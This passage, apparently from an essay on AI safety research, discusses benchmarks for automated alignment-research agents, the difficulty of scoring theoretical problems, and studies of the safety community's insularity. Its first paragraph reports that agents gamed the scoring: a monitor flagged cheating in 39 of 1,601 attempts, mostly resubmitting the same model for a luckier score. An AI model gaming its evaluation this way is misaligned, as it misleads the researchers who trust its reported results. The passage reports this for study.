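The agents also seemed to benefit from building on one another's work. In single runs on flattery, removing the shared forum lowered the result from 23.3% to 17.1%, and removing the survey of earlier research lowered it from 29.4% to 20.7%. Chen and colleagues call these figures only suggestive. Scoring also gives agents a reason to cheat, and a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a luckier result.

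Most theoretical work has no benchmark like this. Chen and colleagues themselves give eliciting latent knowledge as an example of a task that is hard to supervise. A benchmark for it would have to record what a model knows in cases where people can't find out. If they could, they wouldn't need the method. A benchmark for corrigibility would have to use one of the competing definitions, and an agent could score perfectly on it while failing the others. For counterpossibles, researchers agree on the right answer in only a few simple cases.

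Some theoretical problems do have a score, such as ARC's comparison with random sampling. The AI Safety Formalization Atlas, which Mario Brčić maintains, collects computer-checked proofs and gives verdicts on solutions to the open problems in *Math for AI safety*. In each case, somebody first had to turn a vague question into an exact one. At ARC this took years, and the people who did it earned no score for that work.

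A manager who can buy a measured improvement in two days will find it hard to justify paying someone for a year to look for a better definition. Chen and colleagues describe a related danger, that agents can't work on failures nobody has learned to measure. They also worry that some harder failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days. Testing a remedy for these could take many long runs, so alignment might improve more slowly than capability. However, if machines take over the problems that have scores, people will have more time for the rest, and Chen and colleagues suggest that humans should choose or build the benchmarks. But theorists would benefit only if someone paid them to work on questions not yet ready for a benchmark.

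### Studies of the field's insularity

Two studies have examined how closed the wider safety community is. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into one community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied four of its activities: building the community through forums and career advice, forecasting AI, writing research papers, and running prize competitions. Their descriptive evidence can show how these activities reinforce one another, but not how often outsiders take part or whether the community's claims are wrong.

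Their account fits theoretical research in one respect, because the forums that recruit people are also where much of the theory appears. But it doesn't distinguish a theorem that anyone can check from a forecast that depends on shared assumptions. The abstract and introduction drew three comments when someone posted them to LessWrong. Two were about how hard the text was to read, and none discussed the argument.

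Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics, the study of present harms such as bias, from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. After excluding anyone with only one paper, they found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields. The figure was 73.5% for collaborations that involved a safety researcher and 68.2% for those that involved an ethics researcher.

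The overall figure is higher than both of the others because a collaboration across the divide counts against both camps. Of every 100 collaborations, about 47 were within safety, 36 within ethics and 17 between them. Safety researchers therefore took part in 64 collaborations, of which 47, or roughly 73%, were with one another. These numbers are consistent only if every author they count belongs to one camp or the other. Yet 51% of the authors in the network had published on both subjects by the study's own classification, so the divide may be less sharp than it appears from the headline figure.

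The study provides little evidence about alignment theory. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints and did not look at forums, where most agent foundations work appears. They also measured the distance between safety and ethics, but the outsiders who matter most to a theorist are logicians, game theorists and philosophers. A study of theory would have to count how often researchers in these fields coauthor papers with alignment theorists or build on their results.

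For FAR AI's *Big Picture AI Safety*, a researcher interviewed 17 safety experts and deliberately avoided technical detail. The mistakes the experts saw in their own community included insularity and relying too much on theoretical arguments. The second complaint concerns only how much weight people put on such arguments, and 17 interviews can't establish how common that opinion is.
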